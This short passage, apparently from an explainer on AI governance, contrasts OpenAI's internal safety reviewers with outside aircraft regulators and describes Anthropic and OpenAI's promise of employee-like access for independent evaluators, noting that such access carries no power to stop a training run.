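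The reviewers who can veto OpenAI's training runs all work for the company, whereas an aircraft maker has to convince an outside regulator. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and the plan includes offices, access badges and company laptops. They could look for overlooked reasons to doubt the companies' safety claims, but access alone would not give them a regulator's power to stop a training run.
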